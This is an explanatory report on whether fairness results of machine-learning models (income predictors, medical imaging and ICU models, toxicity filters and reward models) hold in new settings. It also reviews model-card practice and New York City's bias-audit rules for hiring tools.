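In an invented example, a model catches 90% of advanced cases and 50% of early ones, regardless of the patient's group. At the home hospital, groups A and B have identical figures. The table shows group B's figures at two other hospitals, while group A's figures are the same at all three.

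| Group B | Home hospital | Hospital where illness is rarer | Hospital with more early cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Advanced cases among the ill | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share flagged | 24% | 13.5% | 20% |
| Precision | 67% | 30% | 60% |

Where illness is rarer, equalized odds still holds, but 67% of flagged patients in group A are ill, compared with only 30% in group B. Where more cases are at an early stage, the model misses twice as many of group B's ill patients as of group A's. This violates equalized odds, even though the model treats patients at the same stage alike.

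A hospital can count flags without knowing who is ill. If it assumes the old error rates still hold, it can solve the first formula for prevalence. This is the simplest version of a method that Asiaee and Aryan use to estimate fairness without new labels. Where illness is rarer, it gives (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 5%, which is correct. At the hospital with more early cases, it gives 14%, but the true figure is 20%. Staff there would conclude that group B had become healthier, when the model was actually missing more of the group's ill patients. The hospital can't tell these two explanations apart by counting flags, so it needs some labeled cases.

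Unequal error rates also make a model's overall results less likely to hold in a new setting, as in the earlier example of a filter moved to a platform with more AAL comments. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) shows that equalized odds is equivalent to a kind of stability, in which performance stays the same when the share of each group among the ill and among the healthy changes.

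Demographic parity, which requires the same share of flags in every group, is much more fragile. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can satisfy it under two different sets of prevalences only by coincidence. If the error rates are equal across groups, for example, parity can hold under both sets only if prevalence changes by the same number of percentage points in every group.

### Income predictions across US states

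For years, researchers tested fairness corrections mainly on UCI Adult, a dataset from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset. They also found the cutoff unusually high, since only about one in nine women and one in eight Black people earned that much. A standard model was more accurate for Black people (91.4%) than overall (85%), largely because "no" was nearly always the right answer for Black people.

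Ding and colleagues built replacements from a larger census survey. These cover five prediction tasks, including income, employment and public health insurance, with separate data for all 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. The researchers trained an income model on one state and tested it on the other 49. They then repeated the test after setting separate thresholds by race so that the model satisfied demographic parity in the training state.

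Accuracy and the racial gap in predictions could each rise or fall, and a model that satisfied parity in one state could violate it in another. This is expected from the algebra, because the share of people who earn over $50,000 differs between states and groups. The main experiment therefore doesn't show that equalized odds would fail in the same way, although Ding and colleagues report similar results for other fairness criteria in an appendix.

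They also compared one correction for the whole country with a separate model and correction for each state. The state models were slightly more accurate (80.2% against 79.2%), and both approaches brought the national gap between white and Black people to within a percentage point of zero. But large state gaps in opposite directions could cancel out in the national average, as opposite gaps did in the stereotype tests, so a developer who uses one national correction should still check each state.

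Moving a model forward in time did much less damage. A model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its racial gap hardly changed, with or without a correction. However, the test used national data, in which changes in individual states could cancel out.

Some of the variation between states could be noise. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which the effect of fairness corrections depended on how researchers split a single dataset into training and test sets. Ding's income data include more than 30,000 people per state on average, so noise is less of a concern, except perhaps in states with few Black respondents.

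Later work suggests that a method may transfer to a new setting better than a trained model does. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) ran the same procedure on census data from California and Texas, fitting a new model in each state. The fairness constraint left 34.4% of the original disparity between two groups in California and 35.7% in Texas, although the states differ in income levels and in the relative size of the groups. Two states are limited evidence, but the result is consistent with Ding's finding that local fitting helps.

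Researchers still use Ding's data in ways that would miss differences between states. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates models on 120 tasks from eight states and summarizes the results as averages over all 120. Averaging is reasonable for ranking methods, but a user in one state would need that state's figures.

### Skin photographs and intensive care units

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied two medical models moved to new settings. The first was trained on 12,024 cases from two US states to identify 26 skin conditions, plus a category for all others, from photographs and patient information. An answer counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points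 on American patients, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues first compared the patients' ages and found that the Colombian patients were older. They then reweighted the cases to match on age and sex, and found that three of the 27 condition categories differed significantly in frequency. Finally, they matched on condition as well and found that the images differed. For one condition in older women, a typical Colombian case had five photographs instead of three.

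The 12.86-point accuracy gap could partly reflect which conditions each age group had. If older patients in Colombia more often had conditions that are difficult to recognize at any age, the gap would grow even if the model recognized each condition equally well in young and old. Results for each condition would help, but with 1,843 cases spread over 27 categories and several age groups, many combinations of condition and age would have very few cases.

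The second study is a better test of a fairness correction. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on patients from general units to predict, from the first 24 hours of a patient's records, whether they would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups, then moved it to the same Boston hospital's cardiac units, which had 10,442 patients.

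The correction nearly eliminated the equalized odds gap in the general units, reducing it to 0.00001. In the cardiac units of the same hospital, the gap was 0.05 without the correction and 0.16 with it. The accuracy gap between age groups was originally about 7 points in both sets of units. With the correction, it fell to 0.8 points in the general units and rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units.

The likely reason is that the model's errors differed in the cardiac units. The model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but relatively well for them in the cardiac units. An adjustment in their favor would therefore close the gap in the general units and widen it in the cardiac units.

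Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data from the intended site early, so that developers can run such comparisons before choosing a correction. They warn that the comparisons have limited power in small samples, so failing to find a difference doesn't show that the sites are alike.

*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) proposes a more cautious audit for when data from the new site are scarce. It calculates the worst unfairness a model could show on any population within a chosen distance of the test data. In 10,000 trials on one dataset, this worst-case figure usually exceeded the model's true unfairness, as intended. But the user has to choose the distance, and a move from the United States to Colombia could easily exceed it.

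### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the models that are fairest where they were trained are also the fairest elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the training method and settings. Each model detected either one of three conditions or X-rays with no sign of disease. They then tested the models on five other datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness as the difference between groups in how often a model missed illness.

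Training methods designed for fairness worked well in the setting where the models were trained. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults, and some of the fairness methods closed it with little loss of overall performance.

At other sites, the results depended on the task and the patient groups. Overall performance at home was a good guide to performance at other sites in every case. Yang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between fairness at home and fairness at other sites for 16 combinations of task and patient attribute. It was negative in five, so models that were fairer at home tended to be less fair elsewhere. It was positive but below 0.5 in three. In the remaining eight, fairness at home was a reasonable guide, and the correlation reached 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age. A hospital that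 has only the developer's results can't tell which of these cases applies to it.

A gap between women and men opened when a model was moved in the other direction, from California to Boston. The model was meant to recognize healthy X-rays, so a false positive was an ill patient labeled healthy. In California, the false positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Adjusting the model further in California would have accomplished little, because there was almost no gap to correct there.

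Some of the changes may have come from the thresholds. The algebra above assumes a fixed threshold, but Yang and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 separately for each dataset. If they also did this for the external datasets, a change in prevalence alone could have moved the threshold and changed the gap.

Unfairness can also persist from site to site. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading model missed illness more often in female, younger and Black patients across five international X-ray datasets, and that these gaps were larger than radiologists' gaps. Unfair results at other sites are therefore a good reason for concern about a new one, even though fair results offer little reassurance.

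### Choosing models that encode less about the patient

Yang and colleagues also found a way to choose models that did better in a new setting. X-ray models often pick up a patient's age, sex or race while learning to detect disease. To measure this, the researchers froze each model's internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from them. Lower classifier accuracy indicated that the model encoded less about the group.

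The researchers compared eight rules for choosing a model with data from only the original setting, across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model that encoded the least about the patient's group led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps in the external datasets than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original setting. The best training method penalizes a model when a second network can guess the patient's group from the model's features.

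The reported p-value for the comparison of the two rules is about 10⁻⁹³. Yang and colleagues' rank test can't give a value that small with 42 settings, so it must have treated their 1,000 bootstrap resamples as separate observations. The advantage may well be real, but the evidence is much weaker than such a small p-value would normally indicate.

A more recent experiment partly supports the advice. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the information about age, sex and race that a simple linear classifier could read from X-ray features. This narrowed the gaps in missed illness between age groups. But the test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would persist in a new setting.

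Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, studied when removing group information from a model helps. They prove that removal can't improve accuracy if the new patients resemble the training patients, because it only takes information away. They then added known biases to the training sets of five medical image collections, trained models in 660 runs, and tested them on unaltered images. Removal helped the disadvantaged group when the bias affected how its images looked and the group was easy to recognize from an image. It did little for biases in prevalence or labeling, and it lowered accuracy for both groups when group membership was hard to detect.

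*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest objection to removing all group information from a model's features. Without that information, the model must flag the same share of every group. But if illness is more common in one group, a useful model can have equal error rates only if it flags that group more often. Removing all group information therefore makes the error rates differ between groups when illness rates do.

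Parikh and colleagues tested this on data after reducing the number of positive cases in one group. They compared full removal of group information with a milder version that removes it only among people with the same label, which leaves differences in prevalence intact. The table gives the equalized odds gap.

| Data | No removal | Full removal | Removal within each label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
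| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On the Dutch data, full removal made the gap six times as large and lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. On the X-rays, however, attempting full removal halved the gap, which agrees with Yang's results. One reason may be that the removal was incomplete, since a classifier could still guess the patient's sex better than chance.

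The milder version also passed a test of simulated prevalence changes. Its equalized odds gap stayed between 0.03 and 0.05, while its demographic parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32. Parikh and colleagues changed only prevalence, so the result confirms what the algebra predicts but doesn't show what would happen at a real hospital.

It therefore makes sense to prefer the model that encodes less about the group when models perform equally well, but forcing a model to encode nothing about the group is risky when prevalence differs. Data from the new site also helps, since Yang and colleagues judged all the other rules against the rule of testing every model there and picking the fairest.

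### Testing again at each hospital

Medical researchers have long used external validation, which means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed. *KAISEN* (2026) describes how outside researchers tested a widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was much worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it than its developer had reported, and it missed a large share of cases at the recommended threshold.

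One external test isn't enough to establish how a model will perform at the next hospital. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls to test models at every clinical site before use. But when Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation and relied on the developer's own assessment.

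*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* sets out steps for testing a model at a single hospital. Staff first test the model on past records, then on more recent local patients. They then run a silent trial, in which the model scores current patients but doctors don't see the results. This can reveal practical problems, such as missing data, without affecting care. Doctors start using the predictions only after the silent trial, while the hospital checks whether patients benefit.

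The test has to include the hospital's own equipment and procedures, because differences in scanners, image compression or how the laboratory prepares tissue can change a model's results even when the patients are similar. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* explains that the College of American Pathologists distinguishes a technical check on selected data from validation in the real clinical environment.

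A model's average performance at a site can also hide problems. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divided each new hospital's patients into those who resembled the development data and those who did not. The model did markedly worse on the unfamiliar patients at every hospital. These patients were a small minority at two hospitals and a substantial share at three others. For the first two, the paper suggests using the model but assessing unfamiliar patients another way. If one demographic group contains more unfamiliar patients, excluding them would deny that group the tool more often, so a hospital should also check which patients it excludes.

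Hospitals can test a model at a new site and report the results by group. *Predicting Agitation Events in the Emergency Department Through Artificial Intelligence* reports a test on 630,000 emergency visits at a hospital that had not contributed to the model's development, with separate results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The hospital belonged to the same health system and the visits came from the same period, so this was an easier move than one to another country.

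A model retrained on local data still needs these checks. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* tested an existing model of prolonged opioid use on patients in the American veterans' health system. Retraining improved the model's overall performance, but disparities remained for Hispanic patients, people who had used opioids before and people with several serious illnesses.

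*From Bedside to Bench* goes further, arguing that no tool can ever be fully validated because patients and medical practice change. Ding's results suggest that a few years may matter less than a move to another state, at least for income predictions. A hospital can change more suddenly, for example when it buys a new scanner or starts treating a different kind of patient, so it makes sense to repeat the test after such events as well as at regular intervals.

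Tests run after doctors start using the model are harder to interpret because the model may have changed what happens to patients. If doctors treat a flagged patient in time, the predicted crisis never occurs and the flag looks like a false alarm. If they respond faster to flags for one group than for another, the measured false positive rates will differ even if the model's error rates were originally equal for both groups.

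## What a model card should say, and what cards do say

A model card should describe what the developer has already tested, because the staff of a hospital or platform need to know this before they test the model on their own data. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed these documents because developers were releasing models with very little information about their errors, so the people affected often found the errors first. For example, Joy Buolamwini noticed while a graduate student at MIT that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women.

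The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine parts: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are groups and conditions that may affect performance, such as skin type or lighting. The developer lists the factors likely to matter, then the ones tested, and explains any difference between the two lists.

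Mitchell and colleagues want model cards to report results for combinations of groups as well as for single groups. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men.

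One of the two sample cards in the paper describes Perspective's toxicity classifier. It rules out using the classifier for fully automated moderation or for judging specific individuals. It also compares two versions of the classifier on sentence templates and warns that templates cover only a small set of very specific comments. The warning was justified, since Borkan and colleagues found more bias on real comments than on templates.

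The card would have helped less with the uses that followed. It describes the intended uses as "a wide range", with moderation support as one example, so a developer who wanted to clean training data would have found no reason in it not to use the model. It gives no threshold, no prevalence, and no measure of agreement among the crowdworkers. It lists race as a factor, but the test only swapped identity words, so the results don't cover dialect.

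### Nine fields for a bias filter

Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to adapt their list to each kind of model. The failures in the earlier cases suggest nine fields for a bias filter's card.

| Field | What the developer should state | A failure it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | Which of the five uses the tests covered: cleaning data, blocking outputs, re-weighting answers, training rewards or grading models | Researchers used a comment moderation score to measure political incivility |
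| Labels | Who labeled the data, under what instructions, and how often they agreed | Annotators who didn't know that a tweet was in AAL were more likely to call it offensive |
| Languages, dialects and countries | Separate results for each one tested | NSFW-T flagged 16% of harmless prompts in Standard American English and 44% in Chicano English |
| Error rates by group | Both error rates for each group, with sample sizes and intervals | Opposite leanings on gender and race cancelled out in an average |
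| Threshold and prevalence | The threshold used, and the share of test items that were harmful | Perspective's scores assumed that half of all comments were toxic |
| Meaning of the score | What the number estimates, and on what scale | Users may read a reward model's score as an absolute quantity |
| Version and changes | A fixed version number and a list of changes | Retraining changed Perspective's scores, and with them the HELM ranking |
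| Known failures | Specific examples, including ones that outsiders found | Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text |
| Never tested | Groups and uses for which no results exist | Tests on identity terms gave no warning about dialect |

Sample sizes matter because rates from small samples are imprecise. If a filter flags 5 of 100 harmless comments in a dialect, the false positive rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If the same rate came from 2,000 comments, the interval would run from about 4% to 6%. A card that listed 5% for one dialect and 8% for another, with 100 comments each, would be weak evidence that the filter treats them differently. Combinations of groups have even fewer comments, so intervals are more important for them.

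The paper's other sample card, for a model that detects smiles, gives 95% intervals for the model's error rates. It also says that annotators judged each person's gender and age from a photograph. A text filter's card needs a similar note about its group labels, because a row labeled "Muslims" could refer to comments by Muslims or comments about them.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a slider that shows the error rates at each threshold. A table with four or five thresholds would probably be enough for most users. The "never tested" field is the easiest to fill in because it requires no new experiment. A line such as "AAL: not tested" is enough to show a user which test to run first.

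### A sample card for the fairness reward model

The entries below come from the paper by Hall and colleagues, including its section on limitations.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use | Re-weighting the votes of 32 chains of reasoning. Not tested for the other four uses. |
| Labels | GPT-4o-mini labeled 255,000 reasoning steps. It agreed with human raters on 75% of a sample (kappa 0.23). The raters, three of the developers, agreed with each other on 88% (kappa 0.61). |
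| Languages, dialects and countries | English only. The stereotypes and test data reflect the United States. No results by dialect. |
| Error rates by group | To be added, with sample sizes. The paper reports gaps between groups. |
| Threshold and prevalence | No threshold. Temperature of 0.2 with Llama models and 0.01 with Mistral. GPT-4o-mini labeled 21% of training steps biased. |
| Meaning of the score | The estimated probability that GPT-4o-mini would label a step unbiased, averaged over the steps. It is not the probability that the decision is fair. |
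| Version and changes | 2025 release, built on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. |
| Known failures | Less likely to detect subtle bias than openly stated stereotypes. Counts every step equally, even if it had no effect on the decision. With Mistral on COMPAS, the equal opportunity gap was larger than under majority voting. |
| Never tested | Other languages and cultures, calibration within groups, and groups defined by age or disability in the three new settings. |

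Hall and colleagues disclose nearly all of this apart from the error rates by group, so writing the card would have taken little extra work. The entry on the score's meaning may be the most useful one for a court or an employer, because the score describes the reasoning, and fairer reasoning can lead to the same decision. In one of the paper's examples, two chains of reasoning about the same defendant both end in "high risk", but one scores 0.83 and the other scores 0.70 because it cites his race.

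The sample card omits the paper's most impressive result. On BBQ questions held out from training, the reward model raised accuracy by more than 25 points over a majority vote. A developer could include that result as long as they made clear that these questions came from the same source as the training data. Someone with a different task should expect a smaller benefit.

The line about Mistral under "known failures" would also correct the published card's claim that both gaps fell on every task.

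### Three published cards, field by field

The next table compares three other cards with the nine fields. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a guardrail model. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward* (2024) describes an open reward model that NVIDIA advertises as "leaderboard topping". The third card describes "bias-reward-model", which the user SaketR1 uploaded to the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

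| Field | Llama Guard 4 | Nemotron reward model | "bias-reward-model" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | Screening a chatbot's prompts and replies | Customizing responses during language model development | "More information needed" |
| Labels | Follows Meta's safety categories; no figures on agreement | Human labels, with a link to the dataset | Dataset given as "None" |
| Languages, dialects and countries | English, and an average over seven other languages | "May not work" outside English | Missing |
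| Error rates by group | Missing | "Not Applicable" | Missing |
| Threshold and prevalence | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Meaning of the score | "Safe" or "unsafe", plus the category violated | One number, called a reward score | Missing |
| Version and changes | Results compared with Llama Guard 3 | "v1.0" | Software versions only |
| Known failures | Outdated knowledge, many images, deliberate attacks | A general warning about toxic output | Missing |
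| Never tested | No list | No list | No list |

Meta's card is the most informative of the three. It gives the true positive rate, false positive rate and F1 for English (69%, 11% and 61%) and for the other languages combined (43%, 3% and 51%). A developer can see from these figures that the model misses more than half of the unsafe replies in the other languages. The card also reports that the true positive rate in those languages was two points lower than for Llama Guard 3.

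The card's averages can still hide large differences. If the true positive rate were 49% in six of the seven languages and 7% in Thai, the average would still be 43%. The English figures average over 13 categories of harm, so someone who wants to filter hate speech can't find the rate for that category. Meta's definition of hate names 11 characteristics, including national origin and gender identity, but the card gives no error rates for any of them. A table of those rates might have prompted someone to investigate before Stranisci and colleagues reported in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) that Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of their Central American mentions.

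The card also omits the test set's prevalence, but a reader can estimate it. With R for the true positive rate, the definition of F1 gives the precision:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{F_1\,R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.61\times0.69}{1.38-0.61}\approx 0.55$$

If 55% of flags were correct at those error rates, about 16% of the test items must have been harmful. This is a rough estimate because the published figures are averages over categories. On a service where 1% of replies are unsafe, only about 6% of flags would be correct at the same error rates. A developer who used the F1 of 61% to forecast the classifier's performance there would greatly overestimate it.

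All these figures are for screening a chatbot's replies. Meta also recommends the model for screening users' prompts, but the card gives no separate error rates for that use. Another Meta document, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, says that prompt text should be in English and that developers must test other languages themselves. The card says that the model supports multilingual prompts, so a developer who read only the card could easily miss that advice.

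The bias section of NVIDIA's card lists "None" both for measures taken against unwanted bias and for participation of affected groups. This is more useful than omitting the section, because a developer learns that no bias testing supports the model's leaderboard rank. Other entries look like boilerplate. The performance metrics are "Throughput and Latency", which measure speed. The known risks include producing "socially unacceptable or undesirable text", although this model outputs only a number. The card doesn't mention the relevant risk, which is that the model scores biased text too highly.

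NVIDIA's template has since improved. The bias section for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, a general language model, names BBQ as the test used and age as the characteristic with the worst results. A reward model's card could include the same two facts, although BBQ tests answers to questions and would need to be adapted for a model that outputs scores.

Software generated the third card from the training run, and the uploader left the description, intended uses and data sections blank. The training settings are complete and list 21 steps per pass with 128 examples per step, which implies about 2,600 training examples. The mean squared error is 0.006, so predictions are typically within about 0.08 of the labels. But the card leaves out what the labels measured and whether a high score means more bias or less. A developer who guessed the direction wrong would reward the most biased answers. The page shows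 no recent downloads, and the model may be one person's experiment, not meant for others.

Even a very short change log can be useful. Skywork, a developer of open reward models, states at the top of one card that it removed 4,957 training pairs because they overlapped heavily with RewardBench's prompts. This gives readers reason to be suspicious of the earlier version's RewardBench score.

A summary figure may also not show which type of error a model makes. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the larger model an F1 of 82.9% on one public moderation dataset and 79.3% on another. An F1 of 83% could mean that 95% of flags are correct and the filter catches 74% of harmful items, or that the two percentages are swapped. A platform worried about wrongful removals would want the first filter, so it needs to know both percentages.

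### How complete cards are

Across thousands of models, cards also tend to describe training better than limits. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table gives the percentage of cards with each section.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
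| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Popular models had better cards, but more than half of the top 100 still had no evaluation section. Of all cards with an evaluation section, 26.9% discussed actual results, which amounts to about 4% of all cards. The true share may be higher, because the method classified sentences and could miss results in tables, where many developers put them. The results usually covered whole test sets rather than particular groups. Of the sections on uses, 8.1% mentioned uses to avoid.

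Automation helped with one field, environmental impact, where model-building software had written 85% of the sections. Software can automatically record a training run's emissions or settings, but it can't determine who labeled the data or which groups the developer forgot. It could prompt developers for that information, and *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) looks at nudging them in this way.

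Newer surveys had mixed results. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards from Hugging Face and found that more than 90% covered evaluation metrics and about 60% named out-of-scope uses. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) extracted information on about 98,000 models into a standard inventory of each model's components. It found training datasets for 39% of models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%.

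The 17% for limitations is almost identical to the 2022 figure, but the two studies used different methods, so the match is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The 2026 study also found intended uses and metrics for 0% of models, which can't be right for cards in general, given the other two surveys. The extraction tool probably failed to read those sections.

Surveys that count sections may also make cards look better than they are. The "bias-reward-model" card has a heading for intended uses and limitations, so a keyword search could count it as complete. NVIDIA's card has a bias section, and Meta's has sections on evaluation and limitations. None of the three includes an error rate for any group. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) instead compares ten cards with ethics guidelines. Earlier studies had praised half of those ten, so the sample should represent good practice more than average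 practice.

Often the developer has no group results to disclose. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarizes a review by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy of 56 studies of hate speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, fewer than the 25 that reported computing costs. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to include a fairness analysis as earlier ones. But as long as most researchers don't measure error rates by group, a better template alone won't get those rates reported.

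### Whether cards change what users do

A complete card helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. Liang and colleagues tested part of this by writing cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was roughly 600 words long. They uploaded the cards in two batches and compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models.

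In the first batch, of 26 models, weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. In the second batch, of 16 models, they rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after each upload included Thanksgiving, and the holiday should have affected the comparison models too. A benefit in only the smaller batch is weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

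Downloads are also the wrong measure of whether a bias filter's card works, because a card that warns people about high false positive rates in AAL might succeed by reducing downloads. A more relevant experiment would ask developers to choose a filter for a described population, show half of the developers each filter's error rates by group, and record their choices.

Perspective's history partly supports the complaint that people ignore model cards. Its card ruled out judgments about specific individuals, yet researchers used the scores to rate politicians' tweets. But the card did not warn against using the scores to clean training data or rank language models, so even careful readers could have made those mistakes.

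Developers can't predict every use of a model, so a list of forbidden uses will be incomplete. They do know which texts, groups and uses their tests covered, and a user can compare a list of those with a new setting, even one the developer never imagined. General disclaimers are much less useful. They may protect the developer, but they don't help a user work out what would go wrong. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production.

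Cards can also do some good even if most users never open them. Mitchell and colleagues wrote for policymakers and people a model has harmed, as well as developers. One auditor who reads a card closely may find a problem that affects thousands of users. But developers choose what to publish unless a law requires disclosure. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card is only as reliable as its writers. They doubt that standard formats can prevent misleading results, and they also recommend outside audits.

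The 40 minutes that Liang and colleagues spent on each card covered only the writing. Measuring error rates by group takes much longer, because someone has to collect and label texts for each group. When a card lists a group as "not tested", a user who serves that group will have to do this work.

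## Whose data a bias test must use under New York City and EU law

A deployer whose users don't appear in a filter's test results may hope to rely on a test that someone else ran. For hiring tools, New York City requires a yearly bias audit and limits whose data the auditor may use. Starting in December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of some systems to use data that suit the place of use. Most bias filters fall outside both laws.

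### The yearly audit and its impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from screening job applicants or candidates for promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two:

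$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate for a group}}{\text{selection rate for the most selected group}}$$

The department gives an example with 14 combined groups. These are four of them:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
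| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio for that group would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but must still report the group's size and selection rate. The rule doesn't require confidence intervals, which would show how uncertain a ratio based on 17 applicants is.

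For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss bias if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, but men make up 80% of the top 5%. The impact ratio is 1.00 even if the employer interviews only that top 5%.

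The rule sets no minimum ratio. In another of the department's examples, the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

The impact ratio measures demographic parity, not error rates. That makes the audit practical, because employers rarely learn how well the people they rejected would have done the job. But it also means the audit can't show whether a tool treats equally qualified people alike. In an invented example, a tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants in group A and 10% of the unqualified ones. Half of group A is qualified, so the tool selects 45% of the group. The table shows three possibilities for group B.

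| Group B | Share qualified | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Share selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as group A | 50% | 80% | 10% | 45% | 1.00 |
| Fewer qualified applicants | 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% | 0.69 |
| More errors | 50% | 60% | 30% | 45% | 1.00 |

With more errors, the tool rejects 40% of group B's qualified applicants and only 20% of group A's, yet the ratio still looks perfect. With fewer qualified applicants, the ratio falls to 0.69 although the tool's error rates haven't changed. Two employers could therefore get very different ratios from the same tool just because different people apply to them, so it is especially risky to rely on a ratio calculated from another employer's data.

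### Other employers' data and test data

The city's rule distinguishes historical data, which come from real use of the tool, from test data, which come from anywhere else. Which data an employer may use depends on how long it has used the tool.

| Employer's situation | Audit with other employers' historical data | Audit with test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has never used the tool | Allowed | Allowed |
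| Has used it, but has too little data | Allowed if the employer gives the auditor its own data | Allowed |
| Has enough data of its own | Allowed if the employer gives the auditor its own data | Not allowed |

A vendor can therefore pool its customers' data and arrange one audit for all of them. The employers must hand over their data, but the rule doesn't require the auditor to report each employer's own ratio. Suppose ten employers each contribute 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Nine select half of both groups, and the tenth selects half of group A and a quarter of group B. The pooled ratio is 0.95. The tenth employer can publish that figure, although its own ratio is 0.50.

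Pooling can also make fair employers look biased. Suppose one employer selects 60% of applicants from each group and another selects 20%. If 90% of group A applies to the first and 90% of group B to the second, the pooled ratio is 0.43, while each employer's own ratio is 1.00. The auditor already has the data to publish each employer's ratio next to the pooled one, which would reveal both problems.

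Civil society groups had hoped the law would require something closer to local validation. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described the law as making employers account for how their systems behave toward "the actual population of job seekers". But under the final rule, a first-time user can meet the requirement with data from a different population.

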